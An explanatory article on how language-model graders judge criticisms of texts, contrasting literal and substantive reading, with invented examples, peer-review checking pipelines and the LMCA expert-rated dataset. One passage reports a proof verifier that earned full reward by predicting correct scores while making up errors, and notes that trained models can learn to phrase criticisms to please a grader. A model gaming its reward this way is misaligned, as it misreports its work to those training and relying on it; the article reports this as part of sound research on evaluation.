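# Literal and substantive reading by model graders: judging a criticism by its wording or by its underlying concern

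## What does it mean for a grader to read a criticism literally?

A language model can judge whether a criticism of a text is sound by reading the criticism literally or substantively. A model that reads literally checks the words of the criticism against the text, while one that reads substantively checks whether the problem behind those words exists in the text. The two readings usually give the same verdict. They differ when a critic describes a real problem loosely, or writes something that sounds like a criticism but points to no particular problem.

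A grader is a language model that scores or judges a text. Much of the literature calls this an "LLM judge" (LLM stands for large language model), and some authors use that name only for models that evaluate the output of other models. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) extends it to any model that applies a rubric (a written scoring guide) to text, whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Discussing graders of criticisms requires the wider sense, because both people and machines write criticisms. Each item in a rubric is a criterion, for instance "the criticism identifies a flaw that exists in the paper". A grader may score one text at a time or choose between two, which *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) calls single and pairwise grading.

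Even a detailed rubric leaves room for interpretation. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* uses the example of an OpenAI rubric for detecting political bias, which relies on terms such as "objectivity" that different political traditions understand differently. The grader has to settle on one meaning. When it judges a criticism, it also has to interpret the critic's sentence and the target text, meaning the paper, argument or answer being criticized.

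### Where graders judge criticisms

Peer review is the most obvious use for model graders. Kim, Yoon and colleagues note in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) that the conference AAAI-26 ran AI reviewers on all 22,977 of its main-track submissions, too many to check by hand. In their study, 45 scientists needed 469 hours to rate 2,960 individual criticisms, nearly ten minutes each, so the team built a benchmark that applies the scientists' criteria automatically. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) treats the correctness of individual criticisms as a separate subject of evaluation from the quality of a whole review and the effect of feedback on the people who get it.

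Research assistance needs the same skill. Someone who asks a model for objections to a draft will often get more than they can use, and must work out which ones hold. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a grader for critiques of arguments in fields such as philosophy and AI safety strategy, where there is rarely a verifiable answer. Its authors see the grader as a step towards reward models, whose scores are used to train other models.

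Developers already use graders' scores of criticisms to train models that check mathematical proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier, a model that learns to score proofs and list their errors. The developers noticed that the verifier could earn full reward by predicting the right score while making up the errors, so they added a grader, called a "meta-verifier", to judge whether the listed errors exist and whether they justify the score. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a single grader prompt both to measure verifiers against expert annotations and to reward them in training. A grader's misreading matters more in training than in a one-off evaluation, because the model being trained can learn to phrase its criticisms in whatever way the grader accepts.

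### An invented example

The following example and its figures are invented. A consultancy publishes a report estimating that a regional investment programme creates 400 jobs. The consultants count 200 direct jobs, which the programme pays for, and multiply by 2.0 to include the jobs that arise when new workers and suppliers spend their money. Published multipliers for such programmes run from 1.1 to 2.3, so the total could be anywhere from 220 to 460, but the consultants do not mention this range.

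One critic writes, "The cost-benefit analysis ignores displaced jobs." Displaced jobs are those that disappear elsewhere because the programme draws workers or customers away from existing firms, so the net gain is smaller than 400. The consultants weigh costs against gains and leave out displacement, but they never use the name "cost-benefit analysis". The grader finds no analysis by that name and rejects the criticism for attacking something the report does not contain.

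The criticism could be reworded as "Where the report weighs costs against gains, it leaves out displaced jobs." This removes the ground for rejecting it, even though the report is no better. The underlying concern, which is the problem that a criticism points to, stays the same.

Another critic writes, "There is no sensitivity analysis." A sensitivity analysis recalculates a result under different assumptions to show how much the result depends on each. The report has a section with that title, but the consultants vary only the discount rate there, which is the percentage by which they mark down future costs and gains. The grader finds the section and calls the criticism refuted.

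The criticism is false as a claim about which sections the report has. But the discount rate doesn't affect the job count, since 200 times 2.0 is 400 at any discount rate. The multiplier could move the total anywhere from 220 to 460, and the consultants never vary it, so the section doesn't help a reader judge how far to trust the figure of 400. The critic overstated the point, and a grader might reasonably take something off for that. A verdict of "refuted" goes much further, because anyone relying on it would conclude that there is no problem to fix.

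A last critic writes only, "The assumptions are questionable." This time the grader is generous and awards a high score, reasoning that the consultants assumed a multiplier of 2.0, that published values go as low as 1.1, and that the headline figure may be far too high. The reasoning is correct, but none of it comes from the critic, whose sentence would fit any report that makes assumptions.

A literal reading judges a criticism by whether its words, as written, match the target text, while a substantive reading judges it by whether its underlying concern is true of that text. A criterion can also be read either way. If the criterion is "discusses the uncertainty of the job estimate", a literal grader could accept a report in which the consultants remark that all estimates are uncertain, whereas a substantive grader would look for some indication of how uncertain this one is.

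### Two opposite errors

The grader of the displaced-jobs and sensitivity criticisms rejected a sound point because of its wording. The grader of "the assumptions are questionable" made the opposite mistake of over-reading, crediting the criticism with a point the critic did not make. A substantive reading looks for the concern in the critic's sentence, and if there is none, the grader has nothing to check, however poor the report may be. Over-reading can look like careful substantive reading because the grader has examined the report closely and found a real flaw in it.

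Crediting the sensitivity criticism is closer to over-reading than it first appears, because that critic did not mention the multiplier either. But the critic did name a missing analysis with a known purpose. Anyone who knows what a sensitivity analysis is for can check whether the report has one that covers its main figure, and will find that it doesn't. A reader can't check anything similar from the word "questionable". The rest of the text can also affect whether credit is justified. If the critic had gone on to complain that the consultants should have tried other discount rates, the critic clearly would not have had the multiplier in mind (or have read the section), and giving credit for the multiplier point would be over-reading.

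Human raters also have this problem. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected expert ratings of criticisms and found it hard to score a vague critique that hints at a good objection the rater can already see. Critiques by language models were particularly difficult because some made a correct point, apparently by accident, and then showed no grasp of it in what followed.

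Cooper and colleagues' rubric generally gives zero to a critique whose only point is that a position does not justify its claims. Calling one specific claim unjustified without giving a reason should still score low unless the claim is obviously suspect, and an argument that the claim is false should score much higher. On that scale, "the assumptions are questionable" is worth about nothing and "the multiplier of 2.0 is questionable" slightly more. A critic who adds that published multipliers start at 1.1 has begun to make an argument. Cooper and colleagues also tell raters to read both texts "somewhat literally", so literal reading is not an error in itself, and it would have produced the right score for the vague criticism.

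A grader's instructions can favour one reading of a criticism. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had the model Grok 4.5 check 7,747 claims from reviews and decision notes on 101 papers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Their pipeline first rewrites each criticism as a statement that can be marked true or false. For example, a request to add an ablation (an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributes) becomes a statement that the paper reports one. The checker then receives the original sentence, the statement and the whole paper. It may return "refuted" if it can quote at least eight consecutive words of the paper as evidence. Its instructions are to disregard whether the criticism is important or fair.

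Under those steps, the invented criticism "There is no sensitivity analysis" would become "the report contains a sensitivity analysis", which is true as worded, and the first line of the section would probably supply the eight words. The prompt also allows a "partial" verdict when a paper has related material that falls short of a full answer. The sensitivity criticism belongs in that category, but whether the checker puts it there depends on what it takes a full answer to be. The pipeline produces no checkable statement for a pure judgement such as "the discussion is too vague", and presumably none for the vague invented criticism, "the assumptions are questionable", so the checker has less to elaborate on. Liu and colleagues wanted to count criticisms that the paper itself contradicts, and a strict rule is a reasonable choice for that purpose.

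Kim and colleagues instead asked their scientists whether the main point of the criticism is correct, meaning that the issue exists in the paper, and whether it is clearly stated. The displaced-jobs criticism passes that test even though its label is wrong.

### What sets these errors apart from other grader biases

Most well-known grader biases concern features unrelated to a text's meaning. A grader with position bias tends to favour an answer because of its place in the order, and one with length bias, also called verbosity bias, tends to favour the longer answer.

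Position bias is much smaller in the strongest models than it used to be. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the order of two answers and counted how many verdicts changed, beyond those that change when a judge gets the same prompt twice. The swap changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts for five LLM judges from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024. Smaller models show more bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far verdicts departed from an even split between the positions, and found 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B.

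The evidence on whether judges favor longer answers is less settled. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tests several small and older models. When people had rated two answers equal but a judge picked a winner, it chose the longer one 68.7% of the time. In contrast, the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested marked padded answers down.

These experiments all compare answers, so they apply to criticisms only by analogy. In any case, neither bias could have produced the verdicts on the jobs report. The grader saw one criticism at a time, so order could not affect its scores, and it gave the highest score to the shortest criticism, which was four words long.

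A grader may also misjudge a criticism because it lacks the relevant knowledge, which is a different failure from reading literally. Krumdick and colleagues compared graders with experts who had marked 1,200 model answers to questions in finance, mathematics and reasoning. Without a correct reference answer, graders agreed well with the experts only on questions they could answer themselves. When GPT-4o chose between two answers with its own answer as the reference, its agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) fell from 0.86 to 0.16 on questions it had got wrong. Expert-written references restored most of the lost agreement. Similarly, a grader that cannot explain what a multiplier is might reject a criticism of the multiplier. A grader that reads the sensitivity criticism literally may be able to explain that a discount rate cannot change a job count,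 but still not apply that fact in its verdict.

That leaves general harshness or leniency, a rater's tendency to score everything low or everything high, which educational researchers call severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average, although all 12 correlated about equally well with human scores (between 0.47 and 0.56). Calibration against a sample of human-scored essays removed the offset.

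Adding or subtracting a constant can correct a grader's harshness or leniency, but not literal reading or over-reading. Suppose, again with invented scores, that an expert gives the displaced-jobs criticism 0.7 and the vague one 0.1. A harsh grader gives them 0.6 and 0.0, and a lenient one gives them 0.9 and 0.3. Both rank the criticisms in the same order as the expert, so shifting each grader's scores by a constant recovers the expert's. A grader that takes the displaced-jobs criticism literally and over-reads the vague one might give 0.1 and 0.7. Its average is 0.4, the same as the expert's, so by that measure it is neither harsh nor lenient, but it ranks the two criticisms in the wrong order.

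With real graders, the cause of a low score is harder to identify. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that on some rubrics every LLM judge gave lower scores than the human raters, apparently where the meaning of a score level depended on conventions that the raters knew and the written criterion left out. Literal reading of the criterion would explain the gap, but so would a reluctance to give top marks or assumptions that the models share from training, and the study's data were not enough to distinguish the three. A low score for a sound criticism is therefore weak evidence of literal reading unless the grader's stated reason depends on the wording, as it did with the missing "cost-benefit analysis".

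## How does a technicality come to sink a sound criticism?

Several systems that check peer reviews split each review into separate criticisms, rewrite each criticism as a statement that a model can check, search the paper for evidence, reach a verdict and count the verdicts. Each step can lose part of what the reviewer meant, so the checker may reject a criticism the reviewer didn't make.

Liu and colleagues published the prompts for their NeurIPS pipeline, so we can follow a criticism through it. An invented comment on a machine-learning paper might read, "The new method may win only because it had more training data. Please add a baseline trained on the same data." (A baseline is an existing method that the authors compare with their own.) The underlying concern is that the paper's main comparison is unfair.

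### From a comment to a checkable statement

The pipeline first has the model copy out "the smallest span that makes one point about one topic". The invented comment would probably become two spans, one per sentence. The checker doesn't receive the rest of the review, so it would judge the request for a baseline without the reason for it, which is in the other sentence and gets a separate verdict.

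*Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), a study of how similar reviews have become, splits up reviews differently. Its prompt tells the model to divide a long point only when its parts need different fixes. One new baseline would address both invented sentences, so the model would probably keep them together. The prompt also tells the model not to add facts, fixes or severity that the reviewer did not state, which should limit over-reading.

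Liu and colleagues' pipeline would next rewrite the request as something like "The paper reports a baseline trained on the same data." This is true if the authors ran even one such baseline, on any dataset and at any model size. The reviewer wanted it for the main result, but had no need to spell that out to a human reader. The prompt in *Twice-Told Critiques* keeps the negative form ("The paper does not report X"), but a single X anywhere in the paper still makes the statement false.

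The model then labels each span by type and by what could settle it. The prompt for this step explicitly requires a literal reading: "Label what the words say, not what the reviewer might have meant." The labels don't determine the verdict, but they determine which claims count as "concrete", meaning facts or requests that the paper itself can settle. The study's headline figure covers only concrete claims.

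### From the statement to a verdict

The checker now looks for the item in the paper and chooses one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | When the checker should give it | Evidence it must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | The paper contains what the reviewer called missing, or contradicts the reviewer | A quotation of at least eight consecutive words |
| Partial | The paper has something related, but not a full answer | None specified |
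| Upheld | The reviewer called something missing and a search did not find it | At least three search terms |
| Unsettleable | The paper's text cannot settle the matter | None specified |
| Unclear | The checker cannot tell | None specified |

Suppose a paper's main result concerns a large model, and its appendix adds, "We also trained the baseline on the same data for our smallest model." A grader could cite that sentence to mark the criticism "refuted", but the main comparison would still be as unfair as before.

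The right verdict is "partial", and some of the prompt's rules favour it. The checker must never guess "refuted", and must answer "partial" when a paper explains something badly. But the checker sees a request for a same-data baseline and a sentence reporting one. To tell that the sentence doesn't fully answer the criticism, it has to work out which result the reviewer was worried about.

The instruction to ignore importance and fairness may make this harder. Its purpose is reasonable: to keep the checker's view of the reviewer's priorities out of a factual verdict. But a checker that ignores importance may also overlook why the reviewer wanted the baseline, and without that reason it can't tell a full answer from a merely related one.

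Counting the verdicts then removes the remaining context. If the grader marks the invented comment "refuted", it adds one to the number of mistaken criticisms, just as a comment by someone who skipped the relevant page would.

### One passage against a whole text

The invented request is an omission claim, a criticism that the text lacks something. Such claims are easy to refute because one passage that looks like the missing item is enough. Confirming one is hard because a checker has to rule out the item everywhere in the text, including appendices and captions, and under every name the authors might have used. A search for "baseline", for example, could miss one that the paper calls a "data-matched control".

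According to Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) in *When Absence Is Evidence*, failing to find something justifies the answer "no" only if the evidence is complete within its scope and that scope covers the whole scope of the question. A complete index of a conference's main-track papers, for example, can't show that no paper in any track had a certain phrase in its title.

Min and colleagues tested three families of models on 2,500 pairs of questions. Each pair had the same question and observed facts, and differed only in the coverage of the evidence. The models often recognised that evidence was complete even when the text only implied it. But they also tended to treat partial evidence as complete, and so answered "no" when they should have answered "unknown". Changing the prompt mostly traded one kind of error for the other. A checker that made the same mistake would uphold false omission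 claims after an incomplete search, and a search using three terms may be incomplete.

The benchmark leaves out cases where the model does find something, but scope matters there too, since a baseline for the smallest model doesn't answer a question about the largest. Retrieval could make a grader more likely to miss this difference in scope. *Peerispect* (Ghorbanpour, Ebrahimi et al., 2026) describes a system that extracts claims from a review, retrieves relevant passages from the paper and then uses natural language inference to decide whether the passages support or contradict each claim. When a review claims that something is missing, the system will probably treat the passage that most resembles the missing item as the most relevant. If it retrieves the appendix sentence without the main results, the inference model is unlikely to detect the mismatch.

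### How well do models notice what is missing?

Most experiments on whether models notice missing text set a harder task than checking a criticism, because they don't tell the model what to look for. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, then gave models both versions and asked which lines were missing. The best of 14 models averaged 71% on F1, a score that penalises both overlooking removed lines and naming lines that weren't removed. When the researchers inserted lines instead, the three models they tested scored at least 86% on code and about 99.5% on poems.

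Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is the attention mechanism, by which a model relates each piece of text to other pieces, because a gap provides nothing to attend to. In support of this, scores rose by 35.7% on average when a placeholder marked each missing line. These models are now old, but later work has found the same weakness.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied model graders of clinical notes that AI systems write from recorded consultations. They made pairs of notes that differed by one error and counted how often the grader scored the flawed note lower, where guessing would give 50%. Across eight grader designs using the same GPT-family model, the flawed note scored lower 79–94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, and 50–63% of the time when it was a missing fact. A Gemini-family model showed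 the same gap.

The GPT-family graders ran without a reasoning budget. Letting one of the designs reason at length raised its score on omissions from 57% to 67% on a held-out subset. A pipeline that first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note reached 79% on that subset, without extra reasoning. Fox and colleagues think this worked better because "is this fact present?" gives a model something specific to check, unlike "is anything missing?"

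When a reviewer names the missing item, the grader has a specific question to answer instead of an open one. The low scores are therefore better evidence of why a model might fail to raise an omission claim than of how well it would grade one. One finding closer to grading is that the best single-prompt grader flagged 53% of notes from which every trace of a fact had been removed, but only 7% of those where the fact was missing from its proper place and restated elsewhere. One could argue that the second kind of note doesn't really omit the fact. Similarly, a passing mention in a paper could make a missing analysis look present.

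More capable models may still have this difficulty. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) had models review lists of acceptable answers. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters were six to seven times better at spotting a wrong entry than a missing one. For a frontier model the ratio was only about 1.5, but the study could not distinguish the rate at which it reported missing entries from its false-alarm rate on complete lists. The frontier model suggested additions more readily than the smaller models, but it was not clearly better at finding the right ones.

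Models can also overlook an omission when the missing item is named, at least in pictures. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) asked nine recent models about the visibility of an essential part that had been edited out of an image. In 40–70% of cases, the models correctly answered that the part was not visible, compared with 98% for people. When they were wrong, they answered "clearly visible" more often than "hard to see". This is only indirect evidence about text, but if a grader likewise assumed that a paper contains what papers usually contain, it would reject sound omission claims.

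### What the NeurIPS safeguards catch

The eight-word rule is a good defence against that last mistake. Software checks that the quotation occurs in the paper and downgrades the verdict if it doesn't, so the checker can't refute a criticism with a passage it has made up. The three-term rule discourages the checker from confirming an omission after a single failed search. Neither rule tests whether the quoted passage addresses the reviewer's problem. The model still has to judge that, and the invented appendix sentence would pass the software check.

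Liu and colleagues report that the checker refuted 18.2% of 5,527 concrete claims and upheld 34.1%. The remaining 48% or so were partial, impossible to settle or unclear. It refuted 6.8% of conceptual claims, which are evaluations such as "the techniques look incremental", and 15.0% of all 7,747 claims. Counting only clear verdicts raises the overall refuted share for reviewers to 34.2%, so the share depends heavily on how one counts the middle categories.

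The upheld share is too low by design because the checker can uphold only omission claims. When a reviewer correctly points out a wrong table entry or a faulty proof step, the verdict will be "partial" or "unclear". A sound omission claim can also get "partial". Elsewhere in the study, Liu and colleagues ask a model to look for gaps itself and tell it that partial coverage is a gap "if a substantive part is missing". By that standard, some of the "partial" criticisms would count as correct.

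Of the 1,164 refuted claims, 89.1% allege that something is missing, so the refutation rate depends heavily on how well the checker handles omission claims. This doesn't show that omission claims are refuted more readily than others, because they may be the most common kind.

Literal reading also makes the result vulnerable to differences between versions of a paper. The checker read the final, "camera-ready" papers, whereas the reviewers had read the submissions, which authors could later revise. One reviewer was surprised to find no mention of a paper by de Haan and colleagues on imitation learning. The checker rejected this criticism, citing a sentence in the final version that describes the work. That verdict is fair if the criticism is taken literally. But the authors may have added the sentence because the reviewer asked for it, in which case the criticism was correct and led to the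 revision.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge this. They call the refutation rate conservative in one respect, because doubtful verdicts don't count as refutations, but say they cannot tell whether this outweighs the effect of later revisions.

Another of their results raises doubts about what "refuted" measures. NeurIPS had assigned each paper to two independent committees, and criticisms that both raised were refuted about as often as those that only one raised. If refutations mostly caught careless reading, one might expect fewer of them when both committees made the same point. The similar rates would make sense if many refuted criticisms had some merit, though both committees could also have missed the same result because it was buried in an appendix.

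To validate the checker, Liu and colleagues took 25 sentences from a paper and turned each into a criticism that the paper omits that content. They ran each criticism against the source paper, where the right verdict was "refuted", and against an unrelated paper, where it was "upheld". The checker got 48 of 50 right, which is good evidence that it can find content that is there and doesn't invent content that isn't. But the validation didn't test the cases where literal and substantive readings diverge, in which the paper has a related passage that falls short of the concern. In every test case, the content was either fully present or absent. Liu and colleagues also report no comparison of the checker's verdicts with human ones.

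### Keeping the concern attached

A checker could write down what would resolve a criticism before it searches the paper. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) describes a reviewing system, EquiReview-R, that tests each open concern against supporting passages, counterevidence and an explicit "resolution condition". For the invented comment, the condition might be "a same-data baseline for the large model", which restores the scope that the rewriting dropped. But a person or model has to infer that condition from the reviewer's words, and an overly generous inference would be over-reading.

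Another option is to record which of the paper's claims a criticism disputes, as Ou, Walden and colleagues (2025) did in *CLAIMCHECK*. The invented comment disputes the claim that the new method beats the baseline, and a result for the smallest model isn't enough to defend that claim. Likewise, the criticism about displaced jobs would be recorded as disputing the figure of 400 jobs, whatever the critic called the analysis.

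Ou and colleagues annotated 60 reviews of 41 papers that NeurIPS had rejected. They chose rejected papers because the public version is the one that reviewers read, rather than a revised camera-ready version. Annotators identified 168 criticisms of specific claims and could link 120 of them to at least one claim in the paper.

Even experts found it difficult to link a criticism to the claim it disputes. In a pilot, annotators' choices of disputed claims matched with an F1 of only 28.5%, or 45.8% with partial credit for near-matches in wording. They also barely agreed on whether a criticism was well founded (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was below 0.2). The four models tested, including GPT-4o and o1, did worse than the experts at linking, but all four are now old. The dataset also excludes criticisms about key omissions or about the paper as a whole.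 A criticism that a particular claim lacks evidence does qualify, so the method could help with some criticisms about omissions, but not with those that have no specific claim to link to.

*TADDLE* (Duan and Li, 2026) deals with model-written reviews that sound convincing but are wrong about the paper under review. In its example, a review says that a paper "does not extend to multi-class classification" although the paper has an appendix section on it. A literal check gives the right answer here if the checker looks in the appendix. The VERIFY tool in *TADDLE* compares a review's factual claims with the main text, references, descriptions of the figures and a summary of the appendix, which is limited to 500 tokens (words or parts of words) per subsection. The summary would probably still mention a whole section on multi-class classification, but it might omit a single decisive sentence.

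A separate model, trained on expert labels, weighs VERIFY's findings alongside those of three other tools and can override them, so one matching passage doesn't necessarily decide the outcome. On 90 test reviews, the full system identified deficient reviews with an F1 of 0.823. The score fell to 0.744 without VERIFY and to 0.681 without the tool that looks for bias and hostility. These scores are for whole reviews, most of them written by models instructed to commit a particular fault, so they don't show how often VERIFY rejects a sound criticism.

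*Judgment-Grounded Expansion for Peer Review Generation* (Lu, Qu and Gurevych, 2026) treats omission claims in another way. In its system, a reviewer supplies a short judgement, such as "clarity is a weakness", and a model expands it into a full comment. To simulate the reviewer's quality check, another model (o3-mini) assesses whether the comment offers enough evidence. The prompt instructs this model to decide first whether the comment needs evidence, and gives "The paper lacks human evaluation" as an example of one that doesn't. The model marks such comments "not applicable" instead of "insufficient".

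The exemption makes sense because a claim that something is missing has no passage to quote. A grader that required a quotation would mark down every omission claim, or encourage the model writing the comments to cite something irrelevant. A separate check fails any comment that only restates its point without explaining why the judgement is valid. So an omission claim still needs a reason, which Liu and colleagues' pipeline can lose when it splits up a review.

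But the exemption also removes any check on whether the item is missing. Lu and colleagues test for invented evidence only after deciding that a comment needs evidence. A complaint that a paper lacks human evaluation would therefore go untested, even if the paper had a whole section on it.

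## How well do graders judge the substance of criticisms?

Measuring how often graders misjudge criticisms requires criticisms for which someone has already worked out the right verdict. Cooper and colleagues built a set of these from mostly philosophical arguments, which they now call LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). Each entry has a target text, a criticism of it and scores from at least one expert. A grader scores the same criticism without seeing the expert's scores, and does well if its scores are close to the expert's.

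The target texts address what Cooper and colleagues call conceptual questions, such as whether people have free will, which have no agreed method for finding the answer. But experts who disagree about the answer may still agree on whether an argument is good, especially if they can see what it responds to. In one of the paper's examples, someone defends utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right action is the one that does the most good overall. A critic objects that the theory struggles when the amounts of good are infinite. The objection is solid, but it would be almost irrelevant if the defender had claimed only that the theory works in finite cases.

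A grader can rarely settle a case like this the way the NeurIPS checker does, by quoting a sentence. The grader receives the whole target text and has to work out whether the objection damages it. LMCA is therefore a good test of substantive judgement, though it shows little about whether a grader can find a missing analysis in a long paper.

### Two versions of the dataset

The paper on LMCA, dated September 2025 and put online in July 2026, covers 951 criticisms of 442 target texts, with 1,458 ratings. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version from August 2026, with 1,461 criticisms of 560 texts and 2,140 ratings. The published examples and error rates are from the smaller version.

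In that version, 168 of the target texts come from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums. Most of the others come from students' coursework, language models, existing datasets or the team itself. Language models wrote 478 of the criticisms, about half. The team had models write a large number, had its best model judges score them all, and looked for those on which the judges disagreed. It also added some that the judges had scored highly, whether or not they deserved it. This selection makes LMCA harder than a random sample of model-written criticisms, so a grader probably makes errors more often on LMCA than it would in ordinary use.

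Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 criticisms, and five other people rated smaller shares. With a short text and criticism, a rating took about 5 to 15 minutes. Except in a few early ratings, the raters could not see who had written a criticism, though they could often tell when it was a language model. When two raters gave widely different scores, they discussed the case and could revise their scores.

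### Seven scores for each criticism

The raters give every criticism seven scores between 0 and 1.

| Dimension | What the rater asks |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How bad would it be for the target text if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the criticism refute those claims? |
| Correctness | What share of the criticism is true? |
| Clarity | After some effort, can a reader pin down what the criticism means? |
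| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the argument? |
| Single issue | Does it stick to one point? |
| Overall | How good is it, all things considered? |

The split between correctness and strength matters most for literal reading. Under the rubric, adding a false statement to a good criticism usually lowers its correctness but doesn't change its strength. A criticism can also be entirely true but have no strength, for instance because it is a nitpick. The wrong label in the invented criticism about displaced jobs would lower its correctness somewhat, but not its strength. A grader that rejects the whole criticism over the label is treating a correctness problem as a lack of strength.

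A centrality of 0.5 means that refuting the claims a criticism attacks would refute half of the target text's case. A strength of 0.5 means that the criticism halves a reader's confidence in those claims. Multiplying these scores gives 0.25, so the criticism refutes a quarter of the case.

Cooper and colleagues use only this product when they compare raters or score models, because the split between its two factors is often arbitrary. Suppose a critic says that approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, fails some criterion that every good voting system must meet. It does fail the criterion, but the criterion is unimportant. Two raters who both understand this criticism might still score the factors differently. One might decide that the critic is attacking the whole case for approval voting and doing it badly, which means high centrality and low strength.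 The other might decide that the critic has proved a minor point, which means low centrality and high strength.

The same thing happened with a real criticism in the dataset. Its target text claims that approval voting lets people vote honestly without thinking about strategy. The critic replies that voters still have to decide how many candidates to approve, and that this depends on who they expect to win. One expert scored the criticism 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and another scored it 0.34 and 0.94. Multiplying centrality by strength gives 0.34 for the first expert and 0.32 for the second, and both gave an overall score of 0.35.

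To set the overall score, the rater starts with the product and adjusts it for insight, clarity, errors and padding. A perfect refutation written in confused, error-ridden prose might get only 0.5.

### The Aunt Dahlia argument

One target text tries to show that a moral conclusion can follow from purely factual premises. Many philosophers think this is impossible, and call the obstacle the gap between "is" and "ought". The argument, whose characters come from P. G. Wodehouse's novels, runs roughly as follows:

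1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from the premises. According to the text, both premises are descriptive, since the first is about what somebody believes and the second is about whether those beliefs are true.

One critic objects that the argument fails because premise 1 "already contains an 'ought'". The word appears only in a report of what Aunt Dahlia believes. Someone who thinks nobody has moral obligations could accept premise 1 without contradiction, just as an atheist can accept that Aunt Dahlia believes in God. Premise 1 is therefore descriptive, and the criticism fails.

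Another critic locates the problem in premise 2. Bertie's obligation follows only if "everything" includes Aunt Dahlia's moral beliefs. The premise then implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do. That is a moral claim, even though the premise contains no moral words. Someone who accepted premise 1 but denied all moral obligations would have to reject premise 2. The argument therefore derives its moral conclusion from a moral premise, and the gap remains.

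Three experts rated both criticisms. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from the AI company Anthropic, rated the one about premise 1.

| Score | Premise 1 criticism, experts | Premise 1 criticism, Claude Opus 4 | Premise 2 criticism, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00–0.10 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.00–0.20 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.90–1.00 |
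| Overall | 0.00–0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95–1.00 |

Opus 4 came close to the right answer. Its written reasoning called premise 1 "grammatically descriptive" because the premise describes what someone believes. The model then concluded that the premise covertly introduces a moral claim through the content of that belief, called this a well-known fallacy and judged the criticism excellent.

At least three explanations fit Opus 4's response. It may have responded to the word "ought", since premise 1 contains the word and a literal reading would accept the criticism. It may have agreed with the critic's correct conclusion that the argument doesn't bridge the gap, and been lenient about the reason given for it. Or it may have recognised that the argument hides a moral claim somewhere and given the critic credit for finding it, which would be closer to over-reading.

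Cooper and colleagues don't choose between these explanations. They say only that the model reached a wrong conclusion "without actually thinking very much", and that this is fairly typical of model failures. LMCA also doesn't sort graders' errors by cause, so it can't show how many come from literal reading, over-reading or a plain failure to follow the argument.

### Turning scores into an error rate

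The paper's main measure, weighted pairwise ranking error, is based on pairs of criticisms of the same target text. A grader gets no penalty if it ranks a pair in the same order as the expert. If it reverses the order, the penalty is the difference between the expert's two scores, and if it gives both criticisms the same score, the penalty is half that difference. For example, if the expert scores two criticisms 0.9 and 0.2, the penalty is 0.7 for reversing them and 0.35 for tying them.

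When a text has more criticisms, Cooper and colleagues average the losses over all its pairs, and then over all the texts. If the expert gives a third criticism 0.1, there are three pairs. A grader that reverses only the top two criticisms has an error of 0.7 divided by 3, or 0.23. One that reverses only the bottom two has an error of 0.1 divided by 3, or 0.03. They weight the errors this way because a narrow preference matters less and the expert is less likely to be right about it.

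The measure depends only on order, so it isn't affected by a grader's general harshness or leniency. But it can also miss a mistake like Opus 4's. If the model had given the premise 2 criticism 0.95, the pair would have been in the right order and the loss would have been zero, even though the model gave a worthless criticism 0.9.

A second measure, the custom weighted loss, compares the scores themselves. The gap in overall score has a weight of 0.5, strength times centrality 0.2, clarity and correctness 0.1 each, and dead weight and single issue 0.05 each. When the expert scores a criticism below 0.5 for clarity, only overall and clarity count, because an expert who can't tell what a criticism means can't judge its strength well.

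Opus 4's verdict on the premise 1 criticism has a loss of 0.73 against Emery Cooper's ratings. The overall score contributes 0.45 of this, the product 0.18 and correctness 0.10. The total is unusually high, about three times the model's average loss of 0.242 across the dataset.

### Results from 2025

GPT-5 had the lowest ranking error of the models in the 2025 paper, at 0.080. OpenAI's o3-pro followed with 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 with 0.090, but the margins of error (about 0.02 either way) are too wide to separate the three. Random scores had an error of 0.173. GPT-4o, from 2024, was only a little better at 0.146, and two of the smallest models were no better than random.

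A grader that reversed every pair should have about twice the error of random guessing, or roughly 0.35. GPT-5's error was 0.080, so it ordered about 77% of the pairs correctly when each pair is weighted by the gap between the expert's scores. It could clearly tell many good criticisms from bad ones, but it also made plenty of mistakes on pairs that an expert would not consider close.

Some of that error may have come from the ranking prompt, which was short and explained the overall score but left out most of the rubric. A model might therefore have interpreted a criticism correctly but overestimated the credit that raters give for, say, calling a claim unjustified without offering a reason.

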